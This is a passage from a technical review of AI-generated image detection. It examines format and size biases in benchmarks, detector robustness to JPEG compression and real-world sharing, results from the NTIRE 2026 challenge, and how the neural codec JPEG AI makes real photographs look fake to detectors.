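In the first row, detection improves as image quality falls. Zhou and Wang attribute this to format bias, arguing that compression at first does less harm to photographs that are already JPEGs. Starting every file at QF 95 did halve the improvement, from 0.022 to 0.011.

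BigGAN's AUC rose from 0.879 at QF 95 to 0.979 at QF 50. With seven equal groups of fakes, that alone would raise the overall AUC by 0.014, which is more than the whole remaining rise. The other six generators must therefore have become slightly harder to detect on average.

File format may explain less of the anomaly than image size does. When the pictures kept their own size, the score for the same mismatched files fell steadily, from 0.735 to 0.693. It rose only with resizing, which enlarges a 128-pixel BigGAN image four times and most photographs hardly at all. Resizing stretches the compression marks on a BigGAN image into broad, smooth shapes, which an autoencoder can probably reproduce easily. Zhou and Wang also point to BigGAN's low resolution. If so, the anomaly is mainly a size bias, which saving every image at QF 95 cannot correct.

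The sample is small for such fine differences. The 95 per cent margin of error on an overall AUC is about 0.025 either way, by a standard approximation. Comparisons between quality settings are more precise than that because the same images were tested at each one, but a change of 0.011 is still weak evidence. The margin for a single generator with 100 fakes is about 0.04, so BigGAN's rise of 0.100 is unlikely to be due to chance. The audit covers one dataset of older generators and no other kind of processing. It reports only AUC, which can't be used to choose a detection threshold.

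Some of the failures it found have causes other than file format. With its usual noise setting, the perturbation score tended to rank Stable Diffusion 1.5 images as more real than the photographs, with an AUC of 0.408. Matching the formats left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.400. Much weaker noise raised it to 0.534, and much stronger noise lowered it to 0.149. Changing the recognition network in the reconstruction score from AlexNet to VGG made a difference of 0.085, nearly four times the rise that prompted the concern about format.

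### Making the fakes from the photographs

Guillaro and colleagues address bias when they build the training set. Their detector, B-Free, trains on 51,517 photographs and fakes made from them. They give each photograph to a Stable Diffusion model designed to fill in missing regions, but mark no region as missing, so the model regenerates the whole picture with the same content. Other versions replace an object or restore the original background, making six fakes per photograph in total. B-Free also trains on large crops without resizing, so it can't learn to use the degree of shrinking as a clue.

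The team compared several ways of pairing photographs with fakes. All the versions below used random blur and JPEG compression in training. The figures are averages across seven recent generators and three sets of social media images.

| Training fakes | AUC | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from descriptions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Regenerated from the photographs | 0.947 | 81.4% |
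| Regenerated, with replaced objects | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| The same, with more replacements and processing | 0.993 | 96.4% |

Regenerating the photographs barely changed the ranking but added nearly 20 points of accuracy. Closer pairs therefore helped mainly by producing a threshold that still worked on new images.

In one test, Guillaro and colleagues compressed GenImage's fakes to about the same quality as its photographs. B-Free scored 89.3 per cent, UnivFD 65.5, Wang's ResNet-50 51.3 and NPR 50.7. NPR scored 87.0 per cent on a different dataset, and the team suspects that such uneven results come from biases in the data. But the older detectors were trained on ProGAN images, so their low scores must be partly due to unfamiliar generators.

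B-Free may still have a format bias. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, object that it doesn't match the file formats of real and fake images. They also show that when an autoencoder rebuilds a photograph, it puts back fine detail of the kind JPEG removes, so the fake has more of it than the original. A detector can learn that difference instead. SAFE, a detector that relies on such detail, caught 93 per cent of these reconstructions, but far fewer after Chen and colleagues removed the highest frequencies. B-Free's random compression during training should reduce the problem but, by Grommelt's argument, won't remove it.

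Their remedy, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), copies the highest-frequency DCT coefficients from the photograph into its reconstruction and then blends the two:

x = r · photograph + (1 − r) · reconstruction

where r is a random share. On GenImage with all the fakes saved at QF 96, a detector trained on plain reconstructions scored 86.2 per cent and one trained with DDA scored 95.5.

### Two recent claims of robustness on GenImage

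*Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces STAL, which has some of the strongest results on GenImage under JPEG compression. Its accuracy falls only from 98.6 per cent at QF 100 to 96.2 per cent at QF 60. The method builds on the finding that the spectra of generated images turn upwards at the highest frequencies, while those of photographs keep falling. The detector learns this pattern from a second network that is used only during training.

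Li and colleagues don't say whether they corrected GenImage's file formats. But their scores for eight older detectors match, for each generator, those Chen and colleagues obtained with fakes compressed at QF 96, so at least those scores must come from corrected files.

STAL's result is hard to explain by file format. At QF 60 the photographs and fakes have the same final compression, and the detectors that Grommelt's team trained on mismatched files had already collapsed at QF 95. The photographs were also saved earlier at about QF 96, but Bianchi and Piva's tests suggest that such light compression leaves little trace after a much heavier second compression. STAL also trains on DDA pairs, in which each fake is the same size as its photograph. One possible leak remains, because the teaching network receives a less processed version of each pair, in which the difference in fine detail may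 survive.

The case for FAIR, by Haque, Murshed and colleagues (2026), is weaker. During training, FAIR gives an existing detector extra numbers describing each picture's broad layout, to stop it relying too much on texture. These numbers are then discarded. On GenImage, FAIR raised accuracy from 82.4 to 90.4 per cent for PatchCraft and from 86.9 to 91.0 per cent for AIDE, which combines CLIP features with fine detail. After compression at QF 95, PatchCraft with FAIR was 18.55 points ahead of the original, but at QF 50 it was behind.

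Haque and colleagues trained the detectors on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images with their default settings, and they mention neither format bias nor matched files. The omission could matter a great deal, because AIDE scored 86.9 per cent in their test but 61.2 per cent in Chen and colleagues' test, where the fakes were compressed at QF 96. On GLIDE images, it scored 91.8 per cent in the first test and 54.6 per cent in the second. The two teams may have used different trained copies of AIDE, but a difference that large suggests that much of its usual score on GenImage depends on the fakes being uncompressed.

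FAIR may improve PatchCraft so much at QF 95 because it makes the detector less dependent on file format, shifts the scores to a better place relative to the threshold, or preserves real evidence of generation. Testing PatchCraft with and without FAIR on uncompressed photographs, such as the FFHQ images Grommelt and colleagues used, would help separate these explanations.

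## How do detectors fare on newer generators and on images altered in circulation?

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Others are autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it. A detector that does well on ProGAN and StyleGAN may do badly on these, or even on later GANs. In one of the tests below, NPR, the detector that compares neighbouring pixels, caught 98.9 per cent of ProGAN fakes but only 8.4 per cent of those from R3GAN, a newer GAN.

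Pictures in circulation also tend to change several times. Somebody crops a picture, an app shrinks and recompresses it, and the next person takes a screenshot. The order of these changes matters. In the earlier JPEG example, the grey wall's columns alternate between 99 and 101, and a save at QF 85 makes it flat. If somebody first doubles the picture's width by copying each column, the columns run 99, 99, 101, 101. This broader ripple has a coefficient of 6.1 at the third horizontal frequency, where the quantisation step is 5, so part of it survives the same save. If somebody instead halves the width by averaging each pair of columns, every column becomes 100 and the trace is gone before compression.

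### Eleven detectors on 25 test sets

*Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* presents AIGIBench, a benchmark with 25 test sets. The fakes in 23 of them come from known generators and face-swapping programs. The team gathered the other two sets from social networks, using hashtags such as #aiart, and from websites where people share AI art. The team retrained 11 detectors on the same ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and ran four tests. The first measured accuracy on each test set, and the second measured it again after compression, noise or resizing. The third varied the training images, and the fourth compared cropping test images with shrinking them.

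SAFE had the best average accuracy, 79.9 per cent, but its results varied widely. It caught 99.8 per cent of the images from FLUX.1, a recent diffusion-type model, but only 1.8 per cent of those from DALL-E 3. It caught 16.4 per cent of the social network fakes and 8.5 per cent of the AI art. UnivFD caught more than half of the fakes in each of those two sets, but it also misclassified 47 per cent of the photographs in the social network set as fake. No other detector caught more than 40 per cent of the social network fakes or 13 per cent of the AI art.

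These two sets are hard for several reasons. Nobody knows which generators made the pictures or what happened to them afterwards, and the team removed the obvious fakes. The photographs came from existing research collections rather than the same websites, so the two classes also have different file histories.

The second task used three kinds of damage: JPEG compression at QF 50, random noise, and halving an image's size before enlarging it again. JPEG compression did the most harm overall. The table gives averages over all 25 test sets.

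| Detector | Photographs correct, original | Photographs correct, QF 50 | Fakes caught, original | Fakes caught, QF 50 | AP, original | AP, QF 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 73.3% | 91.1% | 71.5% | 33.0% | 0.756 | 0.716 |
| AIDE | 88.1% | 98.9% | 67.0% | 1.5% | 0.827 | 0.503 |
| FreqNet | 65.9% | 99.5% | 66.4% | 1.4% | 0.701 | 0.530 |
| SAFE | 96.8% | 100% | 63.0% | 0.0% | 0.826 | 0.487 |
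| NPR | 93.8% | 100% | 41.9% | 0.2% | 0.739 | 0.592 |
| Wang's ResNet-50 | 98.2% | 94.3% | 11.6% | 17.2% | 0.670 | 0.637 |

Four of these six detectors ended up classifying almost every image as real. Their accuracy on photographs rose, as it did when Grommelt and colleagues compressed portraits, so format bias plausibly explains part of the result.

The AP figures show that UnivFD's ranking of the images hardly changed under compression, so lowering its threshold would catch many of the fakes it missed. SAFE and AIDE rank compressed images no better than chance, so no threshold would help them. The study recommends FreqNet alongside UnivFD as the best compromise across all conditions, but FreqNet is nearly useless at QF 50 and is recommended because of its results on noise and resizing.

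In the third task, rotating, recolouring or masking the training images raised average accuracy by at most two percentage points and lowered it by as much as six. These changes don't resemble compression, so the result is not evidence against training on compressed images. In the fourth task, cropping images instead of shrinking them made a bigger difference, mostly to false positives. SAFE wrongly flagged 37 per cent of photographs when the program shrank them to fit and 3 per cent when it cropped them, while the share of fakes it caught fell only from 66.5 to 63.0 per cent.

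Detectors trained on images from newer generators also become worse at ranking fake images above real ones after compression. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *RealHD*, trained general-purpose networks on a collection of uncompressed images that includes recent Stable Diffusion and FLUX output. Xception had an AUC of 0.952 on unprocessed test images, 0.733 at QF 90, 0.621 at QF 75 and 0.537 at QF 50. They also gave the networks a map of how disordered the noise is in each part of a picture. This raised the AUC of all three networks above 0.997 on unprocessed images, but the gain mostly disappeared under compression. At QF 90, the map raised EfficientFormer's AUC from 0.701 to 0.768 but lowered the AUC of the other two networks, with ResNet-50's falling from 0.675 to 0.567.

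### Shared, printed and scanned pictures

Artificial compression only approximates what happens to images online. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) introduced RRDataset, which uses images that were actually shared. According to *SPECTRA-Net* (2026), which describes a detector tested on the dataset, it has 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, which its makers passed between eight platforms in two to six rounds of sharing. They also printed, scanned or rephotographed the images to make other versions, since a fact-checker may only have a newspaper page or a photo of a poster. The label depends only on the original source, so a scanned print of a generated image still counts as generated.

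The *SPECTRA-Net* detector detected 76.7 per cent of the original fakes but only 45.4 per cent of those that had been printed, scanned or rephotographed. Its accuracy on real pictures stayed between 85 and 92 per cent. Like JPEG compression at QF 50, these alterations mainly caused the detector to misclassify fakes as real.

In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 other detectors on this collection, including one of their own. Balanced accuracy ranged from 47.7 to 84.4 per cent, where guessing gives 50. NPR scored 48.3, UnivFD 51.1 and B-Free 69.5. The best was DINO-Det, which was trained on blurred images. It uses DINOv3, a vision network with seven billion parameters that was trained on unlabelled pictures. RRDataset still has a size mismatch like the one in GenImage. Jiang and colleagues found that its real pictures average about 1,345 by 1,101 pixels and its fakes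 660 by 681.

### The NTIRE 2026 challenge

The most optimistic recent figures come from a competition reported in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset contained 108,750 real images and 185,750 fakes from 42 generators. The competition had 511 registered participants, and 20 teams submitted valid final solutions.

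The organisers took more care than most to limit bias. They wrote the generators' prompts from descriptions of the real images, so that the real and fake images show similar subjects. They also matched the fakes to the real images in size, shape and JPEG quality. The training set they supplied contained images from 20 open-source generators. They kept most of the strongest models, such as Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, for validation and testing.

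Half of the test images had no distortions added. The others went through one to five distortions in sequence, drawn from different groups such as blur, noise and compression, each at a random strength. The 36 kinds of distortion included repeated JPEG saves, cropping, changes of perspective and attacks designed to erase watermarks. Real and generated images went through the same process, and the test included distortions missing from the supplied training program. The published results cover nine teams.

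| Team | Pretrained networks | AUC, clean | AUC, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | Six DINOv3 | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| Ant International | Two DINOv3, the seven-billion-parameter size | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | One EVA-CLIP | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| INTSIG | Five, mostly DINOv3 | 0.985 | 0.913 |
| vincentlc | One SigLIP2 | 0.953 | 0.873 |
| UESTC | Two CLIP and two SigLIP | 0.973 | 0.868 |
| Reagvis Labs | Five, plus a small noise-based network | 0.945 | 0.860 |
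| PSU | Seven of various kinds | 0.923 | 0.841 |
| Shallow Real | One DINOv3 | 0.995 | 0.834 |

INTSIG's published clean average, 0.990, does not match its scores on the two test sets, so the table uses the mean of those scores. EVA-CLIP and SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from captioned images.

The winner, MICV, scored 0.9974 on clean images and 0.9723 on distorted ones. These scores mean that it rated a real image as more likely to be fake than an actual fake in about one pair in 385 on clean images and one in 36 on distorted ones. Shallow Real had the third-best clean score and the worst distorted score of the nine, so accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to robustness even among strong entries.

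The two leaders both started from large pretrained networks, trained them on about a million images or more, applied several distortions at a time during training, and averaged the outputs of more than one network. Ant International's heaviest setting applied six distortions to every image. The company trained one of its two networks only on distorted images and the other on a mixture of clean and distorted ones.

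The report on the challenge does not show which of these factors mattered most, because the entries differ in many ways at once. Combining networks is not enough by itself, since PSU used seven and came eighth, well behind TeleAI-TeleGuard, which used one. The amount and variety of training data is more likely to have mattered most. Both leading teams adjusted all the weights of their pretrained networks. When Ojha and colleagues did that to CLIP using ProGAN images alone, accuracy on other generators fell sharply. Retraining a whole network is probably much safer when the fakes in the training data come from dozens of generators.

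That variety also makes the test images more familiar to the detectors than the organisers intended. MICV bought images from commercial services, including Nano Banana Pro, GPT-Image and Seedream, and the test sets contain images from Nano Banana Pro itself and from other versions of GPT-Image and Seedream. TeleAI-TeleGuard inspected the validation images and added three distortions that seemed to match them. INTSIG trained on RRDataset, AIGIBench's test images and part of GenImage. These are sensible ways to build a good detector, but they mean that the AUCs measure performance on fairly familiar kinds of fake, and that those older benchmarks can no longer provide an independent test of INTSIG's detector.

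The computing requirements are high but not prohibitive. Ant International's system has 14 billion parameters, fills 78 gigabytes of graphics memory and processes 2.21 images a second on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. A picture desk could check 10,000 photographs in about 75 minutes, while a platform with a million uploads a day would need six such processors. Training MICV's system took about eight hours on 32 A100s. Reagvis Labs kept its memory use under four gigabytes by running its networks one after another, but its AUC on distorted images was 0.11 lower than the leaders'.

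### Newer generators at three JPEG qualities

DailyBench, released in July 2026, has a section called FakeBench with images from seven recent generators, including Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2. Detectors did much worse on it than on GenImage. DINO-Det's score fell from 96.8 to 76.5 per cent and B-Free's from 89.3 to 52.7. DINO-Det uses a DINOv3 network of the same size as the one in Ant International's entry, so a huge pretrained network does not guarantee good results on new generators.

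Jiang and colleagues then retrained the detectors on real photographs and fakes made by Qwen-Image, a recent open-source generator. They also compressed FakeBench's images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. FPD is the team's own detector, also built on DINOv3.

| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained, no added compression | QF 90 | QF 75 | QF 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPD | 79.8 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 88.7 |
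| DINO-Det | 76.5 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 82.5 |
| B-Free | 52.7 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 85.1 |
| NPR | 67.5 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 77.7 or 88.7 | 67.8 |
| DDA | 67.7 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 57.1 |
| UnivFD | 49.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 70.9 |

NPR has two figures at QF 75 because the paper's summary gives 77.7, while its results for the seven generators average 88.7. Compression at QF 90 barely lowers these detectors' scores, while QF 50 lowers them by 7 to 27 points.

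The averages somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because detectors withstand compression best on images from the generator they were trained on. At QF 50, FPD scored 97.3 per cent on Qwen-Image and 73.8 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. B-Free was almost perfect on Qwen-Image and scored 66.3 on FLUX.1. Similarly, PatchCraft held up on compressed ProGAN images but not on StarGAN images. The averages also give each generator equal weight, although FakeBench has only 245 fakes from Nano Banana 2 and 274 from GPT-Image 2, compared with about 20,000 from FLUX.1.

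More worryingly, retraining made several detectors worse on pictures gathered online. Across eight test sets, including RRDataset, B-Free's average balanced accuracy fell from 88.6 to 54.5 per cent and DDA's from 84.7 to 50.4, though UnivFD's rose from 52.7 to 62.6. The retrained detectors may have learned traces that only recent generators leave. They may also have learned quirks of how the benchmark was built, since FakeBench's photographs average 512 by 512 pixels and its fakes 777 by 774. Without a test on real and fake images of matching size, the figures at QF 90 and 75 are weak evidence of robustness to compression in general.

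Images from autoregressive generators are not necessarily harder to detect. On images from Infinity, an open-source autoregressive model, FPD scored 96.6 per cent and DINO-Det 96.2 without retraining, although UnivFD still performed at about chance. Jiang and colleagues left Infinity out of FakeBench because it would have made the benchmark too easy. That is reasonable for a stress test, but FakeBench's averages therefore don't estimate how well detectors perform on generators in general.

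AI edits of real photographs are much harder to detect than wholly generated images. In DailyBench's other section, generative models remove or replace an object, or fill in a rectangle, and leave most of the picture unchanged. The best of the 17 detectors averaged 70.8 per cent balanced accuracy on these edits, before any added compression. Retraining on Qwen-Image had greatly improved detection of wholly generated images, but no retrained detector scored above 63.2 per cent here. The NTIRE challenge covered only wholly generated images, so its AUCs do not apply to such edits.

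### Posters, receipts and screenshots

Generators can now also produce convincing text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TextRich*, collected 6,109 images from GPT-Image-2 and 5,986 real ones in six categories: receipts, tables, screenshots, infographics, and commercial and academic posters. They tested five published detectors without retraining them. NPR did best by far, with 89.0 per cent accuracy, catching 81.2 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagging 3.2 per cent of the real images. None of the other four caught more than 17 per cent of the fakes. But NPR caught almost no fake tables, whereas Wang's ResNet-50 caught over 62 per cent of them despite doing badly in nearly every other category.

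Compressing the images at JPEG quality factor 65 cut the share of fakes that NPR caught to nearly zero in all six categories. Shrinking them to 112 by 112 pixels reduced detection moderately, and strong blurring barely affected it.

TextRich attributes NPR's success to fine traces of upsampling, but strong blurring should weaken those traces. File format is another possible explanation, because the fakes are PNGs and some of the real images are JPEGs. But blurring should also weaken old JPEG traces, so format doesn't fully explain the result either.

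NPR's performance fell by very different amounts in these studies, which suggests that robustness depends on the particular trained copy as much as on the method. At a JPEG quality factor of 50, the copy trained for AIGIBench caught 0.2 per cent of fakes, while the one trained on Qwen-Image still had an accuracy of 67.8 per cent.

The team also tested Qwen3.5-27B, a general model that takes pictures and text, on the same images. Its accuracy was 74.3 per cent and much more even across the categories, except for tables, where it detected 6.9 per cent of the fakes. But it misclassified a third of the real commercial posters as fake. The team did not test it on compressed images.

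### Why a challenge AUC is not a newsroom's error rate

MICV's AUC of 0.972 on distorted images is easy to misread as "97 per cent accurate". Detectors with the same AUC can have very different error rates once a newsroom has chosen a threshold. Imagine two detectors that each score 0.9723:

- The first gives 2.77 per cent of fakes a lower score than any photograph and ranks everything else perfectly. With a suitable threshold, it catches 97 per cent of fakes without a single false positive.
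- The second gives 2.77 per cent of photographs a higher score than any fake and ranks everything else perfectly. If the newsroom will accept false positives on only 1 per cent of photographs, this detector catches no fakes at all.

If a picture desk receives 10,000 photographs, 100 of them fake, the first detector catches 97 of the fakes and raises no false alarms. The second can catch all 100, but only by wrongly flagging 274 real photographs. Gushchin and colleagues chose AUC because it avoids fixing a threshold. That is fair to the entrants, but it doesn't show how many fakes a newsroom would catch, or how many real photographs it would wrongly flag, at the threshold it used.

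The challenge data allow only a rough estimate of performance at low false positive rates, because each of the two test sets has about 625 distorted real images, and 1 per cent of those is about six. The published results also give separate AUCs for clean and distorted images. A newsroom receives both and often cannot tell them apart, so it needs one threshold that works for both. If distortion raises the scores of real photographs, some may score higher than clean fakes, and neither AUC would show this.

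The choice of real images matters just as much. The challenge took its real images from large web collections and discarded about 90 per cent of the candidates for reasons such as low resolution and poor quality. A detector's false positive rate can vary widely between collections. With no added compression, the published NPR detector wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the real images in TextRich and about 38 per cent of the photographs in FakeBench.

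## Does the neural codec JPEG AI make real photographs look fake?

Ordinary JPEG compression mostly makes detectors miss fakes, but a newer format, JPEG AI, makes them label real photographs as fake. JPEG AI is a neural codec, which uses neural networks to compress a picture and rebuild it. The committee behind the original JPEG published the core of the new standard in 2025. It reports that JPEG AI files are about 30 per cent smaller than those of the best conventional formats at the same visual quality.

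### From pixels to a code and back

Like JPEG, JPEG AI usually starts by separating brightness from colour, but it then uses an encoder network in place of the DCT. Esenlik, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Overview of the JPEG AI Learning-Based Image Coding Standard* that one network produces 160 numbers for the brightness of each 16 by 16 square of pixels, and another produces 96 for its colour. The networks learn what these numbers represent while training for small files and good pictures, whereas DCT coefficients have a fixed meaning.

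That makes 256 numbers for 256 pixels, so most of the saving comes from the next step, which is rounding. A small extra stream of data lets the decoder predict each number, and the encoder stores only the rounded difference from the prediction. For a colour value y with prediction p,

r = round(y − p), and the decoder uses r + p

If the value y is 5.9 and its prediction p is 2.3, the difference of 3.6 rounds to 4, and the decoder adds this to p to get 6.3. Good predictions produce long runs of zeros, which take up almost no space. The user sets the file size in bits per pixel. A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image takes about 16 kilobytes at 0.12 bits per pixel and 131 kilobytes at 1.0.

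A decoder network then enlarges the code 16 times in each direction. The standard defines three decoders, all of which can open the same file. They need about 8,000, 23,000 and 214,000 multiplications per pixel, according to *JPEG AI* (Ascenso, Alshina and Karabutov, 2025), a tutorial by people who worked on the format. The lightest decoder enlarges the code by pixel shuffling, which interleaves several small grids into one large one. The middle one relies mainly on transposed convolution, which many GANs also use.

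Like JPEG AI, a latent diffusion model ends by passing a compact code through a decoder that upsamples it. Bergmann, Brand and Riess (2025) compare the two designs in *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*. The diffusion model produces its code by removing noise, while JPEG AI computes its code from a photograph and rounds it. The upsampling can leave similar traces in both images.

In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) examined 10,000 portraits and 13,500 other photographs compressed with JPEG AI. The average spectra of these photographs had peaks like those of generated images, but weaker.

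### False positives in nine versions of seven detectors

Cannas and colleagues then tested seven published detectors, two of them in two versions. They compressed photographs from seven collections and fakes from 20 generators at six rates from 0.12 to 2.0 bits per pixel. They left out any collection on which a detector had performed poorly to begin with. As compression increased, the scores of both photographs and fakes moved towards "fake". For seven of the nine versions, the table gives the percentage of real photographs classified as fake.

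| Detector | Before JPEG AI | 0.12 bits per pixel | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 13 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| ResNet-50 trained on latent diffusion images | 0 | 97 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Patch-based network trained on faces | 16 | 96 | 78 | 61 | 32 |
| CLIP features, trained without added compression | 29 | 71 | 66 | 64 | 54 |
| Wang's ResNet-50, a tenth of training images blurred or compressed | 4 | 56 | 35 | 16 | 6 |
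| UnivFD | 2 | 42 | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| Wang's ResNet-50, half of training images blurred or compressed | 1 | 16 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Four of these detectors recover almost completely at 1.0 bit per pixel, but NPR still labels 96 per cent of photographs as fake at 2.0. The rows are not a fair ranking, because each detector was tested on a different mix of collections.

Training with more blur and compression seems to protect Wang's detector from false positives, but mostly because the detector then labels fewer images as fake, whether or not they are. Even before JPEG AI compression, this version missed 51 per cent of fakes, compared with 31 per cent for the version trained with less. At 0.12 bits per pixel, the two versions have almost the same average AUC, 0.71 and 0.70. UnivFD's average AUC, which does not depend on the decision threshold, falls from 0.98 to 0.80 at that rate, so a better threshold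 would recover only part of the lost accuracy.

The averages also hide large differences between collections. At 0.12 bits per pixel, false positives from the CLIP-based detector in the table rose from 18 to 99 per cent on LSUN, a collection of scenes and objects, but fell from 9 to 7 per cent on FFHQ portraits. Cannas and colleagues noticed that strong compression blurred the LSUN pictures much more. Smooth portraits need fewer bits, so they degrade less at the same bit rate. But the ResNet-50 trained on latent diffusion images misclassified 93 per cent of the same FFHQ photographs as fake.

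Cannas and colleagues argue that poor picture quality can't explain the errors, because standard quality measures stay high. Their argument is more convincing at 1.0 bit per pixel than at 0.12. On VMAF, a quality scale from 0 to 100, the collections averaged 74 to 87 at 0.12 and 91 to 97 at 1.0. Blur may well contribute to the errors at 0.12, but the NPR detector fails at every rate.

The spectral peaks may not be responsible either. Mandelli and colleagues found that most neural detectors still catch fakes after the peaks are removed. However, removing peaks from fakes doesn't show what happens when a codec adds them to a photograph.

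Format bias in its training data is another possible explanation for NPR's results. The fakes in that data had no JPEG traces. JPEG AI rebuilds every pixel, so it may erase a photograph's old JPEG traces and make it look more like those fakes. Photographs that have never been JPEGs could test this. If NPR classified them as fake only after JPEG AI compression, format bias would be an unlikely cause. Cannas and colleagues used such photographs, from the RAISE collection, but did not test NPR on them. The CLIP-based detector classified 11 per cent of them as fake before JPEG AI compression and 23 per cent at 0.12 bits per pixel, so a lack of JPEG traces is not enough to make that detector classify a photograph as fake.

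### The opposite error from ordinary JPEG

The team also compressed the same images as ordinary JPEGs. Each cell below shows the percentage of real photographs called fake, then the percentage of fakes missed.

| Detector | Before compression | JPEG, QF 65 | JPEG AI, 0.12 bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 13 / 2 | 0 / 100 | 99 / 0 |
| Patch-based network trained on faces | 16 / 15 | 14 / 34 | 96 / 5 |
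| Wang's ResNet-50, lighter training | 4 / 31 | 2 / 59 | 56 / 20 |
| UnivFD | 2 / 15 | 3 / 36 | 42 / 17 |
| ResNet-50 trained on latent diffusion images | 0 / 46 | 11 / 33 | 97 / 2 |

NPR is right half the time under either format because it labels every image real after ordinary JPEG and nearly every image fake after JPEG AI. Three of the other detectors shift in the same directions, but less strongly. The ResNet-50 trained on latent diffusion images instead labels more images fake after either kind of compression.

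Some detectors miss fewer fakes after JPEG AI compression, but they are no better at recognising them. Cannas and colleagues suspect that strong compression replaces the generator's traces with the codec's own, which the detector mistakes for signs of generation. A fact-checker relying on such a detector would miss fakes saved as JPEGs and wrongly accuse photographers whose real pictures had been compressed with JPEG AI.

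Heavily compressing a photograph once may have a lasting effect on a detector's scores. In a smaller test of another detector, photographs saved at 0.12 bits per pixel kept their "fake" scores when the team saved them again at a higher rate.

### Does retraining help?

Cannas and colleagues retrained the patch-based detector with a fifth of its training images compressed by JPEG AI. Its false positive rate fell from 96 to 65 per cent at 0.12 bits per pixel, from 61 to 25 per cent at 0.5, and from 32 to 16 per cent at 1.0. The 16 per cent rate is about the same as its error rate on photographs without JPEG AI compression. But the retrained detector missed 19 per cent of uncompressed fakes, up from 15.

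They also continued training the existing detector on JPEG AI images alone. This reduced false positives by a similar amount but doubled the share of uncompressed fakes the detector missed, to 31 per cent.

The training images were spread over six compression rates, so only about one in 30 had any particular rate. A larger share might work better, and Cannas and colleagues expect full robustness to take far more JPEG AI images. But the experiment covered only one detector, which was trained only on faces and tested largely on other subjects, so it is weak evidence of how well retraining could work for the other detectors.

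The choice of decoder could matter too. Cannas and colleagues used the heaviest of JPEG AI's three decoders, but phones will probably use the lighter ones, which upsample differently. A classifier trained on one upsampling method can fail on another, so training images should come from all three decoders.

### What happens to splice maps

To locate splices, the team tested TruFor, MMFusion and IFOSN. MMFusion combines several kinds of forensic trace, and IFOSN was designed to withstand compression by social networks. The table gives average F1 over five datasets, including CASIA, Columbia and DSO-1.

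| Locator | Before compression | JPEG AI, 0.12 bits per pixel | JPEG AI, 0.5 | JPEG AI, 1.0 | JPEG, QF 65 | JPEG, QF 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| MMFusion | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| IFOSN | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The localization maps miss parts of pasted regions and mark authentic areas as forged. In an example from DSO-1, the first error appeared under strong compression and the second at every rate shown. TruFor's pixel-level AUC also dropped, from 0.91 to 0.75 at 0.12 bits per pixel, so the locator lost evidence that a different threshold would not restore. More bits usually help, but on one picture MMFusion still marked large authentic areas at 2.0 bits per pixel.

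Cannas and colleagues conclude that JPEG AI harms localisation considerably more than JPEG does. This holds at the lower rates in the table, but at 1.0 bit per pixel the losses are close to those from JPEG at QF 65, and IFOSN does slightly better with JPEG AI. The test did not match the two formats for file size or visual quality, so it can't show which would do more harm in everyday use.

JPEG AI can also help expose a splice. When the team compressed only the pasted region at a low rate and then saved the whole picture at 2.0 bits per pixel, MMFusion found the region much more easily. A final save at 0.12 bits per pixel removed the difference, much as a low-quality final save does with ordinary JPEG.

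### Recognising a JPEG AI image

The header of a JPEG AI file shows its format, but that header is lost when somebody converts the file to another format or takes a screenshot. Bergmann and colleagues propose three cues for such pictures, all easier for an examiner to inspect than the workings of a large neural network.

The simplest method uses colour. JPEG AI separates a picture into brightness and colour, then halves the colour resolution, which makes the fine detail in the red, green and blue channels more alike. A classifier that measures this similarity told JPEG AI images from uncompressed photographs with 86 per cent accuracy at 0.06 bits per pixel and 71 per cent at 2.0. But ordinary JPEG performs almost the same conversion and also makes the channels more alike.

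Another cue reveals whether a picture was saved twice in JPEG AI. Each save changes the picture less than the one before, so the examiner compresses it three more times and measures the changes. When the second save was at 0.75 bits per pixel, the method recognised 92 per cent of twice-saved pictures whose first save was at 0.12, but only about half of those whose first save was at 0.75 or more.

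The most useful cue for false positives looks for rounding, which the codec does to its code and an image generator does not. The examiner passes the picture through a codec's encoder and compares each channel y of the code with a rounded copy of itself:

φ = (y · round(y)) / (|y| |round(y)|)

Suppose a channel contains 0.4, −0.3, 2.1 and −1.2. The rounded copy is 0, 0, 2 and −1, and φ is 0.98. If the channel contains only small values, such as 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, every value rounds to zero and Bergmann and colleagues set φ to 0. Strong JPEG AI compression rounds whole channels to zero this way. The average φ was 0.49 at 0.06 bits per pixel and 0.81 at 0.75 bits per pixel, compared with 0.84 for generated images.

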